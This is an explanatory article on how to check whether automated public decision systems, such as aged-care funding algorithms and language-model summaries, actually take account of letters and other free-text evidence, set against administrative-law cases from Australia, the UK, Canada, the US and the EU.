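# Verifying that automated decision systems weigh the evidence people submit

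## How submitted evidence enters an automated decision, and where it can be lost

In Australia, assessors who interview older people about home care can type notes into free-text fields, but those notes have no bearing on the funding level, because the algorithm that sets it takes no input from them, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*

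Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to help an official make one. The UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales applied the term in *AI and Public Law* (2025) to everything from a computerised decision tree to systems that learn patterns from data. Public bodies use such software to process claims for benefits, care and visas.

Applicants usually supply information in two forms. They answer set questions by choosing from fixed options, and software converts the answers into a number or category, called a structured score. They also send free-text evidence in ordinary language, such as letters, medical reports, statements and notes. Structured scores take little work to produce and treat identical answers identically, but free-text evidence can describe circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the questions. Many systems base decisions mainly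 on scores, so a letter can be on file without affecting the outcome.

An applicant who believes that an agency ignored her evidence can, in many countries, ask for judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. If she succeeds, the court can quash the decision, which usually means the agency must make it again. In England, as Sales explained, the court ordinarily hears no witnesses and orders no disclosure of documents, relying instead on the public body's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. That works less well when officials do not know what their software did with an applicant's evidence. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to decisions by machine learning. Six years later, Sales expected the courts to work out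 case by case which considerations such systems must take into account.

### A letter on its way through the pipeline

The decision pipeline is the series of steps, human and automated, from receiving an application to issuing the decision. In an invented example, Ms A applies for home-care funding. Scores of 40 to 49 give Level 3, and scores of 50 or more give Level 4. Her form alone scores 46. She also sends a letter from her neurologist reporting that she falls at night, and the form has no question about this. A trained model scores the form and letter together at 48, so she stays at Level 3.

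Ms A's letter reached the model, but it could have been lost at several earlier points, starting with intake, where the agency receives documents and attaches them to a file. A web portal may reject the letter's format, or a clerk may attach it to someone else's case. If the letter arrives a week after the form and nothing triggers a second scoring, the score stays at 46 even though the letter is on file. Someone who checks only the file may then conclude that the system considered the letter.

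Paper documents then go through a scanner, and character-recognition software converts the image of each page into text. Handwriting and faint print cause errors, and the back of a double-sided page can be missed. Some errors, such as a misspelt street name, are harmless, but a missing "not" reverses a medical finding and leaves a sentence that still reads normally. The agency therefore needs to keep the source material, meaning the documents as the applicant submitted them, because without it nobody can tell whether the extracted text or a later summary is accurate.

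During extraction, a clerk or a program copies facts from the documents into database fields such as diagnosis, medication or date of last hospital stay. Facts that have no field are left out. The main point of a letter like Ms A's is probably most likely to be lost at this step, because an agency that never thought to ask about night-time falls is unlikely to have created a field for them. The record might show that a neurologist wrote, and when, but not mention the falls.

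Fields can also stay empty because nobody opened that part of the form. In a 2023 trial of the Australian tool, assessors made very little use of its cognition tests until the department stressed their importance partway through, according to a consultant's review in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Mistakes at this stage can be hard to undo. Before a change planned for 29 June 2026, Australian assessors could not edit a finalised assessment even if someone found an omission, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

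Some systems process the text itself instead of fields, and they first shorten long files by retrieval or summary. In retrieval, software splits the documents into passages and selects those that best match a query. If the query concerns washing and dressing, a passage about falls at night may rank too low to be selected. Summaries are often written by a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. A summary can turn "falls when she gets up at night" into "reduced mobility", which is true but repeats something the form already covers and omits the new fact. An official who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

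At the scoring step, a formula or model converts the remaining information into a number or a category. The letter may reach this step and still be given no weight. Even if it changes the score, the new score can fall in the same funding band. This happens to Ms A, who gains two points but stays at the same funding level.

An official then signs off the result. Her screen may show the score and the summary, with the neurologist's letter several clicks away. Sales raised the concern that decision-makers may come to rely unthinkingly on an algorithm's result. An official who does so can sign off without reading the file, whether it is complete or defective.

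The pipeline ends with the reasons letter, which tells the applicant what the agency decided and why. Staff may assemble it from standard paragraphs, or a language model may draft it. By this stage the evidence has already affected the decision or failed to, but the letter may not accurately report which. A stock sentence saying that the agency considered all the information provided will appear even if nobody opened the neurologist's report.

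### Finding the step that fixes the result

The deciding component is the step whose output fixes the result. It may be a formula, a model or a person, and the signature on the decision does not reliably show which. In Australian aged care, a human delegate formally decides the funding level. Yet the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing instructed assessors not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing home-support level, such as from 3 to 4. One of its officials told senators that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm", The Medical Republic reported. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that assessors still had no legal authority to replace the result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Asking who or what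 could have produced a different result from the same file is a practical way to locate the deciding component.

Often it is a fixed formula, a set of rules people wrote in advance that assigns points to each answer and sets a cut-off. The Australian tool is an example. The policy scholar Laura Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, described how it converts an assessor's entries into scores and then applies rules that sort people into eight funding classes. The department says the tool involves no machine learning. A checker who has the rules can list the inputs. If the letter is not one of them, and no one entered its content into a field that is, the letter cannot have counted, and no experiment is needed to prove it. Getting the rules may be the hard part. The Australian department published information about its classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but EconoTimes reported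 that the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts would be able to reproduce results from it.

A trained model has to be checked differently, because its internal settings come from fitting it to large numbers of past cases or texts, not from rules that someone wrote. Language models are trained this way, and they can take in the neurologist's whole letter. Reading the code reveals little about how the model uses that letter. Sales pointed out that learning algorithms discover their own patterns, whereas in an older statistical formula people choose the variables and can see how much each contributes. A letter can therefore be among the inputs but have no effect on the output, or affect it for a reason that no one would defend, such as the letter's length. The checker has to run the model with and without the letter and compare the outputs. One comparison is rarely enough, since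 a language model may give different answers to the same input. In Ms A's case, the cut-offs need checking too, because a fixed rule turns the model's score into a level.

In other systems a person decides with help from a formula or a model. The UK Home Office at one time used a tool that graded visa applications by risk, and Sales noted that the ratings significantly affected the outcomes. An official can't decide the same case twice without remembering the first time, so evidence of how she weighed a submission has to come mostly from records of which documents she opened, what she wrote about them, and how often she departed from the software's recommendation. Sales suggested that automated help could be lawful where the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. If an official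 has no authority to change the result, she isn't the one deciding, and studying how she handles the evidence would examine the wrong step.

### Four questions about the letter

When an agency says that it weighed a piece of evidence, it may be answering any of four questions, and they call for different proof:

1. Did the text reach the deciding component?
2. Did it affect the result?
3. Did it get appropriate weight?
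4. Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose Ms A's letter had reached the deciding component, and the model had still given 46. The letter would have changed nothing. If the agency answered her complaint with a log of the model's inputs that included the letter, it would have shown only that the model received it.

In the case as it stands, the letter raised the score from 46 to 48 but left the level at 3. Whether it affected the result depends on which of these counts as the result, so a careful checker will record both. The level determines how much care Ms A can pay for. The score is the more sensitive measure, because the level depends heavily on the applicant's form score. If the same letter added two points for everyone, it would move a person with a form score of 48 to Level 4 but leave a person at 41 on the same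 level.

The two-point rise also does not show that the letter got the weight it deserved. Ms A needed four points to reach Level 4. If clinicians who know the scale would give her night-time falls five points, she should have scored 51 and the model gave the letter too little weight. If they would give the falls two points, Level 3 is correct. The scores of 46 and 48 cannot settle which is right, so the checker needs an outside standard for how many points the falls are worth. This question is difficult to raise on judicial review because it lies close to the merits of the decision, which the court typically leaves alone.

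Some evidence should carry no weight, such as a second letter that only repeats the first, so an unchanged score does not by itself prove that the system ignored a letter. An unchanged score would be harder to justify for Ms A's letter, which reports something the form had no place to record.

The explanation can also be false even when the evidence was weighed correctly. Suppose two points was fair for the letter from Ms A's neurologist, but the agency tells her in writing that she remains at Level 3 because the letter contained nothing new. Her level would be correct, but the letter did add something. If she believes the explanation, she may leave the letter out of her next application, where it could again supply two of the four points she needs.

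## What the law requires a decision-maker to consider

Whether an agency breaks the law by never reading an applicant's letter depends largely on the statute that gives the agency its power to decide. If the statute requires officials to consider a matter, lawyers call that matter a mandatory relevant consideration, and a court can quash a decision if officials did not consider it.

English lawyers usually trace the doctrine to *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1948). The council let a cinema open on Sundays provided that it admitted no children under fifteen. The owner challenged the condition and lost. Lord Greene explained what a court may check without taking over the decision. In the key passage, which Sales quoted in his lecture, he said that if a statute identifies matters for an authority to consider, "expressly or by implication", the authority "must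 have regard to those matters". Few statutes list everything officials should consider, so courts often have to work out what a statute implies. *Wednesbury* also gave its name to the test of irrationality, under which a court can quash a decision that no reasonable authority could have made.

### The uranium deposit that the brief left out

The leading Australian case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, is about a summary that omitted a company's submission. Under land rights legislation for the Northern Territory, a commissioner held public inquiries into Aboriginal land claims and reported to the minister, who decided whether to recommend a grant. The commissioner also had to comment on any detriment a grant might cause to other people (Wentworth, 1986).

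Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, stood to suffer such detriment. It and its partners had found a rich uranium deposit, Ranger 68, in the far eastern corner of an area called the Barote block. If that corner became Aboriginal land, the traditional owners could veto mining there, and the companies might lose what they had spent on exploration.

At the inquiry, Peko's representative gave vague answers suggesting that the deposit lay in the centre of the block. In July 1981 the commissioner recommended a grant that included the eastern corner. He thought the harm to Peko was limited, because only its eastern prospects fell inside the land. Peko then told the minister, Senator Baume, where the deposit really was and asked him to leave that land out. Baume approved the grant but reserved his decision on nine blocks covered by Peko's lease applications. Peko also contacted Baume's successor, Mr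 Wilson.

After a change of government in March 1983, a third minister, Mr Holding, took over. His department gave him a summary of the land claims awaiting a decision. The summary left out Ranger 68, its location and value, and everything Peko had sent since the inquiry. Holding knew nothing of Peko's submissions when he approved the grant of the remaining blocks.

Peko won in the Full Federal Court, and in 1986 the High Court unanimously dismissed the minister's appeal. Justice Mason, with whom two other judges agreed, reasoned that Parliament had required the commissioner to comment on detriment so that the minister would take it into account. Detriment was therefore a mandatory consideration, even though no section expressly made it one. He held that the minister had to assess it on "the most current material available", which included Peko's correction.

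Chief Justice Gibbs and Justice Brennan held that the law attributes to a minister the facts that his department holds, so Holding's ignorance did not make the decision lawful. Part of a department's job is to analyse and condense material for the minister. If its officials leave out facts that he must consider, his not having seen them does not protect the decision.

Justice Brennan reached the same result for a different reason. Peko had given no adequate reason for keeping the location from the inquiry, so Brennan thought the minister could have refused to look at the new information. But Holding did not know he had that choice, so he never made it. An agency may therefore have a good reason for disregarding a document and still lose because nobody acted on that reason at the time.

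The same reasoning seems to apply whether an official or a language model writes the summary. If Ms A's letter is on the agency's file and the summary omits her falls, the agency cannot rely on the fact that the official read only the summary. Ms A would still have to show that her falls are relevant to something the agency must consider.

Mason also set limits that later courts have kept. The ground is available only where the decision-maker must consider a matter. If the matter is so insignificant that overlooking it could not have affected the decision, the decision stands. Brennan similarly confined the duty to "the salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter", leaving out the minutiae. The decision-maker also generally decides how much weight to give each matter. Mason accepted that a court might intervene where a decision-maker gave no weight to a factor of great importance,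 or far too much to a trivial one, but he preferred to treat such cases as unreasonableness and warned judges against reviewing the merits.

### What officials must, must not and may consider

British courts sort considerations into three categories: those a statute requires officials to consider, expressly or by implication; those it forbids them to consider; and all others, which officials may consider if they think it right. The UK Supreme Court (2020) restated these categories in *R (Friends of the Earth) v Heathrow Airport*, a challenge to the government policy statement that supported a third runway.

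Most disputes about free-text evidence will probably concern the third category, because statutes rarely mention details as specific as night-time falls. The court allowed an exception in this category for matters "so obviously material" that officials must consider them even though the statute doesn't mention them. The test is *Wednesbury* irrationality, so it isn't enough for an applicant to show that most people would have thought the matter worth considering.

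The court then distinguished between never thinking about a matter in the third category and thinking about it but giving it no weight. Never thinking about it is lawful unless the matter was obviously material, because officials have no duty to work through every conceivable consideration and reject each one. Deciding to give it no weight is lawful if that choice is rational.

The Heathrow case was of the latter kind. Campaigners argued that the transport secretary had ignored the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The court found that he had considered it to the extent that domestic carbon targets already covered it, and that his decision, on expert advice, to go no further was rational. The judges expressly left open whether ignoring the treaty entirely would have been unlawful.

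An auditor therefore needs to know why a letter had no effect. If the agency's designers reviewed a sample of doctors' letters, concluded that the form already captured what mattered, and recorded their reasons, the agency could at least argue that it had considered the matter and given it no weight. If the designers never thought about letters, the agency would have to argue that nothing in them was obviously material, which is hard to defend for a neurologist's report of a new danger.

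### When overlooking one document is an error of law

A consideration is a subject, such as detriment to a mining company or an applicant's need for care, and evidence is a document or statement that bears on that subject. Suppose a home-care statute requires the agency to consider the applicant's care needs. The agency could assess Ms A's needs from her form without opening the neurologist's letter. It would have considered the mandatory subject but missed a piece of evidence about it, so she could not win merely by showing that the statute requires the agency to consider her care needs.

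Some statutes avoid this difficulty by requiring officials to consider the submitted text itself. Australia's Migration Act, for example, requires the minister to have regard to all the information in a visa application. A checker should look for such wording early, because it removes the need to argue about whether a particular letter was important enough to require consideration.

Without such wording, courts focus on how important the document is, as the Federal Court of Australia did in *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZRKT* (2013). A man from Pakistan had applied for refugee protection. He told the tribunal reviewing his case that he had studied Persian for two years as part of a private degree, but he could not give a single word of Persian when asked. The tribunal concluded that he had lied about his studies, which helped persuade it that he had also invented his account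 of threats from militants.

The file contained a certified copy of his university record, which showed that he had passed his degree and scored 87 out of 100 in Persian, his best result. The tribunal did not mention the record at the hearing or in its reasons. A lower court inferred that the tribunal had overlooked the record, so it quashed the decision. The minister appealed.

Justice Robertson dismissed the appeal but rejected the lower court's broader reasoning. He held that ignoring evidence relevant only to a finding of fact is not by itself a jurisdictional error, the Australian term for a mistake serious enough to deprive a decision of legal force. He also refused to draw a firm distinction between an applicant's claims, which a tribunal must address, and the evidence for them. He asked how important the document was to the tribunal's task, which depended on how cogent it was and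 its place in the assessment of the claims.

The university record mattered on both counts because it came from outside the applicant's testimony and concerned the point on which the tribunal had started to disbelieve him. Robertson noted that the tribunal had disbelieved the applicant generally. If it had doubted him on one point and then considered whether to believe the rest, the mistake would have looked more like an ordinary error of fact.

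The court did not decide that the man had told the truth. The record could have been false, his memory could have been poor, or the course could have covered Persian culture more than the language. If the tribunal had examined the record and chosen one of these explanations, the court would ordinarily have left that finding alone, even if it was wrong. In an earlier High Court case that Robertson discussed, two judges accepted that a decision-maker can find a person so untruthful that no supporting document would make the account believable. Later in 2013, in another refugee case, the Federal Court of Australia (2013) found that a tribunal had made a jurisdictional error by failing to consider the most recent information about the applicant's country, which bore on a central part of his claim.

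On this approach, the decision could be lawful even if the agency never read a second letter confirming that Ms A has trouble dressing. Her neurologist's letter is stronger because its content is new and it is independent of her. Whether it also affected a central finding depends on how the agency reached its result.

### How much attention is enough

A decision-maker who is legally required to consider a document must do more than receive it. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, had imposed the ban under a statute that required him first to consider a report and the public representations attached to it. He received them on Friday 8 July 1994, and his declaration imposing the ban was dated the next day. He did not read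 the representations that dealt with matters Aboriginal tradition kept secret from men. The court held that he had not considered the representations, and it upheld an order quashing the ban.

One of the three judges, Justice Kiefel, described what considering involves. Twenty-seven years later, as chief justice, she joined a High Court of Australia majority that adapted her description in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). A decision-maker must "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what a person has submitted. They must attend to its contents, bring their mind to bear on the facts and arguments, and appreciate who made the submission. They may then sift the material and give each part whatever weight seems appropriate.

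The plaintiff was born in Sudan and came to Australia in 2006 on a humanitarian visa. After he received a 12-month sentence for assault, the government cancelled the visa and invited him to argue that it should be restored. He wrote that he would face persecution, torture and death in South Sudan. In one letter he wrote, "I don't understand why you would want to send me to my death". The minister's delegate recorded these claims accurately but did not decide whether they were well founded, because the plaintiff could still apply for a protection visa and officials would assess the danger then.

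The majority found this lawful because the delegate had understood the letters and had a reason for giving the claims no weight at that stage. Justice Edelman dissented under the title "A sentence of death", which Honnery (2022), in *Justice deferred*, thought captured the stakes. The plaintiff applied for protection in September 2018 and remained in immigration detention for the two years officials took to refuse him.

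*Plaintiff M1* therefore entitles an applicant to have the decision-maker understand her letter, but not to have it given weight. The majority added that the effort required varies with the length, clarity and relevance of a submission, and that officials need not deal with claims that nobody clearly made. They also distrusted phrases such as "active intellectual process", which courts had used to describe proper consideration, because judges could use them to reopen the merits. But they accepted that a decision may be invalid if officials ignored or misunderstood relevant material, or a substantial and clearly expressed argument.

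A decision-maker can meet the legal requirement by reading a good summary of what a person submitted. In the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the minister had chosen to decide a visa case personally. His department gave him a 13-page summary, 15 pages of draft reasons and 213 pages of letters and other documents. He read only the summary and the draft reasons. The Full Federal Court held that he should have considered the letters directly, partly because a plea in the applicant's own handwriting might persuade him in a way that a summary would not. The High Court accepted that the original might leave a different impression but found no error of law in relying on the summary.

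According to AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making*, a decision-maker may rely on a summary only if it is accurate and includes all the material facts. *McQueen* is therefore consistent with *Peko-Wallsend*, where the summary left out the fact that mattered most to the company.

A summary written by software is less certain to count in the same way. The High Court of Australia relied on the idea that a minister works with the collective knowledge and experience of a department. Sales warned against assuming that a minister's power to act through officials extends to an automated system. An official who reads an AI summary and checks it against the letters is more likely to satisfy the law than one who reads only the summary.

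### Canada and the United States

Canadian courts ask more broadly whether the decision as a whole was reasonable, and they look for the answer mainly in the written reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada set out this approach in *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), after an official cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. A decision may be unreasonable if the decision-maker failed to account for the evidence or grapple with a party's central arguments, although the reasons need not cover every point. Ms A might do better under this approach than in England, because she could challenge a letter that never mentions her falls without first proving that the law required the decision-maker to consider them.

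In the United States, a court can set aside agency action as "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency fails this test if it entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem. The federal road safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring cars to have either automatic seat belts or airbags because it doubted that the belts would do much good, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Because the case concerned a general rule, it is most useful for challenging the design of a scoring formula, though American courts apply the same test to individual decisions.

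### Whether a machine can consider anything

Judges developed these tests for human decision-makers. The description in *Plaintiff M1* refers to a decision-maker's mind, which a formula does not have. If a court read that description literally, no fully automated system could satisfy it.

The Full Federal Court of Australia considered a related problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax officer entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter offering to accept about $839,000 by a certain date and stating that this included interest. Mr Pintarich paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest, saying that the letter had been sent in error and that nobody had decided to waive the interest.

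Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. No official had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter, so there was no decision to hold the tax office to. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep pace with technology, since machines were already making all or part of some decisions without human mental input. He was also troubled that an agency could send someone a formal letter, let them act on it, and then deny having decided anything.

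Under the majority's approach, if software refused Ms A Level 4 and no official thought about it, the refusal might not be a decision. She could then ask a court to order the agency to decide her claim properly, but she might lose a right of appeal that applies only to decisions. Legislatures can prevent this by treating a program's output as an official's decision, as Australia's social security legislation does for programs under the department secretary's control. Such a provision settles whose decision it is but does not explain how a program is supposed to consider a letter.

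Sales described two ways officials could err when using automated systems. They may fail to take a relevant consideration into account if they follow the system's prompt and leave out other things that should affect the decision, or take an irrelevant one into account if they use an output for a purpose it was never meant to serve. Sales suggested that courts examine whether the official thought about four matters: whether the system's inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurately the system performs in live use, how important the factors outside the algorithm are, and how uncertain the causal link between the inputs and the prediction is.

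Factors outside the algorithm matter most when the evidence is free text. A letter that the system cannot read is one such factor, so on this approach the official has to ask how much the letter matters to the case. Sales also observed that an applicant may have relevant circumstances that nobody trained the algorithm to handle, and that the official must not refuse to consider them.

He added that the answer may depend on why Parliament wanted officials to consider something. An automated input may work well if the aim was consistent treatment, but a system that turns the matter into a number may not serve fairness or dignity. A duty to consider the distance to the nearest hospital is clearly about consistency. A duty to consider an applicant's wishes about where she lives seems to be more about fairness or dignity, and a court might insist that a person read her statement.

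One possible approach is to ask whether the system achieves what a decision-maker's mind was supposed to achieve. The system would have to receive the whole text, represent its claims correctly and be able to reach a different result because of them. An auditor can test all three. A court might still hold that meeting these conditions falls short of understanding, particularly where the statute names a person who must be satisfied of something.

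### When the statute makes the score decisive

Parliament sometimes requires a decision regardless of what the affected person submits. The initial visa cancellation in *Plaintiff M1* is an example. Under the Migration Act, the minister had to cancel the visa of anyone who had been sentenced to 12 months or more in prison and was serving a sentence full-time. The plaintiff's sentence was exactly 12 months. The rules of natural justice did not apply, so he had no right to be heard first, and no letter about the danger in South Sudan could have prevented the cancellation. Such letters became relevant only afterwards, when he asked the minister to reverse it.

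A benefits statute could work in the same way. Suppose the law placed everyone who scored 40 to 49 in Level 3 and defined the score solely by the boxes ticked on the form. The content of Ms A's letter would then not be a mandatory consideration, and the agency would be applying the law correctly by ignoring it. A court on judicial review could not order otherwise just because the result was harsh. She would need the legislature to add a question about falls or give someone the power to depart from the score. An audit could still help by showing how often letters contain serious facts that the form misses.

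A decision-maker may have to weigh evidence even when a fixed points threshold determines the outcome. The 2013 regulations for the UK's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, require eight points for the standard rate for daily living and twelve for the enhanced rate. Nobody can override the total, but somebody first has to judge from the evidence which points the claimant should receive. A doctor's letter can affect those judgments, so ignoring it may be unlawful.

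If the cut-off comes from a department's policy instead of legislation, the rule against fettering discretion applies. Where Parliament has given officials a choice, they may adopt a general policy, but they must remain willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception. Sales pointed out that an authority may not pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases. If only the agency's own manual makes Ms A's score final, she can argue that the agency has given up a discretion it had a duty to exercise. If ministers put the cut-off in regulations, a court can also check whether the parent statute allowed them to.

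### The facts an auditor has to establish

Lawyers will argue over which test applies to a case. The auditor's job is to find the facts that each test depends on.

| Legal test | Case or source | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must consider matters that the statute names or implies | *Wednesbury*; *Peko-Wallsend* | Which inputs to the deciding component carry information about each of those matters? |
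| They must use the most current material that the agency holds | *Peko-Wallsend* | What was on file on the day of the decision but missing from what the deciding component received? |
| They must consider anything so obviously material that ignoring it would be irrational | UK Supreme Court, *Heathrow* | Does the text report an important fact that the form could not record? |
| They may rationally give a matter no weight | UK Supreme Court, *Heathrow* | Did anyone decide that the text should have no effect, and what reasons did they record at the time? |
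| Overlooking a document is an error of law if it was important enough to the task | Federal Court of Australia, *SZRKT* | Which findings did the result rest on, and how directly did the document bear on them? |
| The decision-maker must read, identify, understand and evaluate representations | High Court of Australia, *Plaintiff M1* | Does the record state the person's clearly expressed claims correctly and show how the decision-maker dealt with them? |
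| A decision-maker may rely on an accurate and complete summary | High Court of Australia, *McQueen* | Does a comparison with the source material reveal any missing or altered material fact? |
| Reasons must grapple with central arguments | *Vavilov* | Do the reasons respond to the main point of the submission? |
| An agency must not entirely ignore an important aspect of the problem | *State Farm* | What did the designers know about evidence that the formula cannot use, and did they examine alternatives? |
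| A decision ordinarily needs a mental process and an outward expression | *Pintarich* | Who reached the conclusion and when, or which provision treats the program's output as a decision? |
| Officials must not fetter a discretion | Sales | Could anyone have changed the result because of the text, and has anyone ever done so? |
| Officials must apply a score that the statute makes decisive | Migration Act, as described in *Plaintiff M1* | Does the cut-off come from a statute, regulations or policy, and can the text affect the answers that produce the score? |

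## Obtaining the records and a testable copy of the system

To find out whether Ms A's letter affected her score, an auditor needs the records of her case and, if possible, a copy of the scoring system to run again. The agency may keep these in several places, delete some on a schedule, or rely on a supplier for others, so it helps to request each item by name.

| Item | What it is for | What the auditor can do without it |
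|---|---|---|
| Source material | Comparing the letter with the extracted text, the database fields and any summary | Use the applicant's own copy of what she sent |
| The exact input that the deciding component received | Establishing whether the night-time falls reached that component | Check whether any field could have held them, or repeat the extraction with the same software |
| The formula or model version in use on the day | Testing the system that decided the case | Test the current version, which may treat the letter differently |
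| Prompts and settings | Running a language model under the original conditions | Try several plausible settings and see whether the result depends on them |
| Logs | Establishing when the letter arrived, when scoring ran and who opened what | Compare the dates on the documents, and interview staff |
| A way to rerun the case | Comparing the results with and without the letter | Work through a published formula by hand, or compare past cases |

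A prompt is the instructions the agency gives a language model along with the documents. Settings include how much randomness the model uses and how many passages the retrieval software selects.

The auditor should first run Ms A's unchanged file through the copy and check whether the result is again 48. If the copy gives 46, it may be a different version, the input may be incomplete, or the model may vary from run to run. Until the auditor knows which, tests on that copy reveal little about the original decision.

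Auditors rarely get full access to a system and its records. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, by Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, describes a spectrum of access. At one end, an outsider can observe all of a system's inputs and outputs, and at the other, only the outputs. An auditor who has inputs and outputs for many past cases, but cannot run the system, can compare applicants who gave identical form answers, some of whom also sent a neurologist's letter. If their results never differ, the system probably ignores the letters. If they do differ, the cause is less clear, because people who send such letters may also differ in other ways. An auditor who has only the outputs can learn almost nothing about how the system treated one person's letter.

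Sometimes the agency has not kept the records either. EU citizens who wanted to stay in the UK after Brexit applied through the EU Settlement Scheme. Software sent each applicant's name, date of birth and national insurance number to the tax and benefits departments, then applied Home Office rules to the data that came back. The Home Office did not keep records of these checks, so, according to Tomlinson and colleagues, nobody could audit how the software had reached a particular result.

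### Requests and court cases in the UK

Anyone, including auditors and charities with no case of their own, can send a public body a freedom-of-information request. Useful documents to request include data protection impact assessments, data-sharing agreements, training manuals and research on users. Tomlinson and colleagues expected such design documents to become more important in court, but pointed out that they describe what officials intended, which may differ from how the system works.

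These requests can be slow. Legal Action Group, a British legal publisher, described how the charity Public Law Project sent several requests between 2020 and 2022 about a Home Office tool that selects marriages to investigate as possible shams. An equality assessment showed that the tool used eight criteria, but the Home Office had redacted all but two, the couple's age difference and shared travel. The charity waited nearly eight months for the result of one internal review, which revealed that the tool was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. In early 2023, letters exchanged before possible legal action showed that the tool now used six criteria. The Home Office did not say when or why it had changed them, so the charity could not tell whether the two it knew about were still in use.

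A claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months, so she could miss the deadline while waiting for an answer. Sales thought courts should be more willing to extend the time limit for challenges to automated decisions. He also suggested that a public body's duty to explain the facts candidly (the duty of candour) should apply before a claim begins, because a claimant needs to know how the system works to show she has an arguable case.

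The duty of candour depends largely on public bodies policing themselves. Courts usually refuse to order disclosure, but they may order it if something suggests that the public body's evidence is inaccurate. A mismatch between Ms A's letter and the agency's summary could suggest this. In a 2018 case about unaccompanied children seeking asylum, the Court of Appeal found that the government had seriously breached the duty by not giving the High Court important evidence, though not necessarily in bad faith. Tomlinson and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically studied how well the duty works.

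English courts have nevertheless ordered public bodies to reveal calculation tools. In *Ames*, the High Court found it untenable for the Legal Aid Agency to withhold the calculator it used for its offer of lawyers' fees. In *Savva*, the Court of Appeal required a council to explain the mathematical tool it used to set personal care budgets, a decision much like Ms A's.

*Eisai* went further, because it concerned a copy the claimant could run. The drug company Eisai wanted to challenge the model that NICE, which assesses treatments for the English health service, had used to judge whether Eisai's drug was cost-effective. NICE gave the company a read-only version. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, the Court of Appeal held that fairness required a fully executable version, so that the company could try to undermine the model's validity. Ms A would have to persuade a court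 that fairness requires the same for an individual's claim, because *Eisai* concerned a consultation with a company.

### Access and explanation under EU law

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can obtain a copy of the personal data that an organisation processes about them. After Brexit, the UK kept a version of this right. Ms A's copy should include the extracted fields, the summary and the score, since all of them are about her. She could compare them with her letter to see whether the extraction had left out her falls.

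Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so an agency may argue that a decision doesn't qualify because an official signed it. The EU's highest court made that argument harder to sustain in *SCHUFA* (2023), when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A funding score that officials almost always follow might count for the same reason, although in *SCHUFA* the score and the final decision came from separate companies.

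The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, the assessment company gave her a score that indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed the minimum she would need:

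- the personal data that went into each factor
- the formula
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its account was accurate.

The EU court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This helps an applicant, but an auditor may still need the formula. UK courts may take account of the ruling but do not have to follow it.

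Explanations can also be hard for experts to use. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several types of machine-generated explanation for a credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, should eventually produce better records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, and the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing eligibility for public benefits and examining visa and asylum applications. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were running late. The new date for Annex III uses is 2 December 2027, according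 to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

Some systems will have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explained that a supplier that lawfully put a system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same design without additional obligations. The 2024 text, however, set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Even a compliant log may have limited use, because Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A log could record that a model scored Ms A's case without preserving the text the model received.

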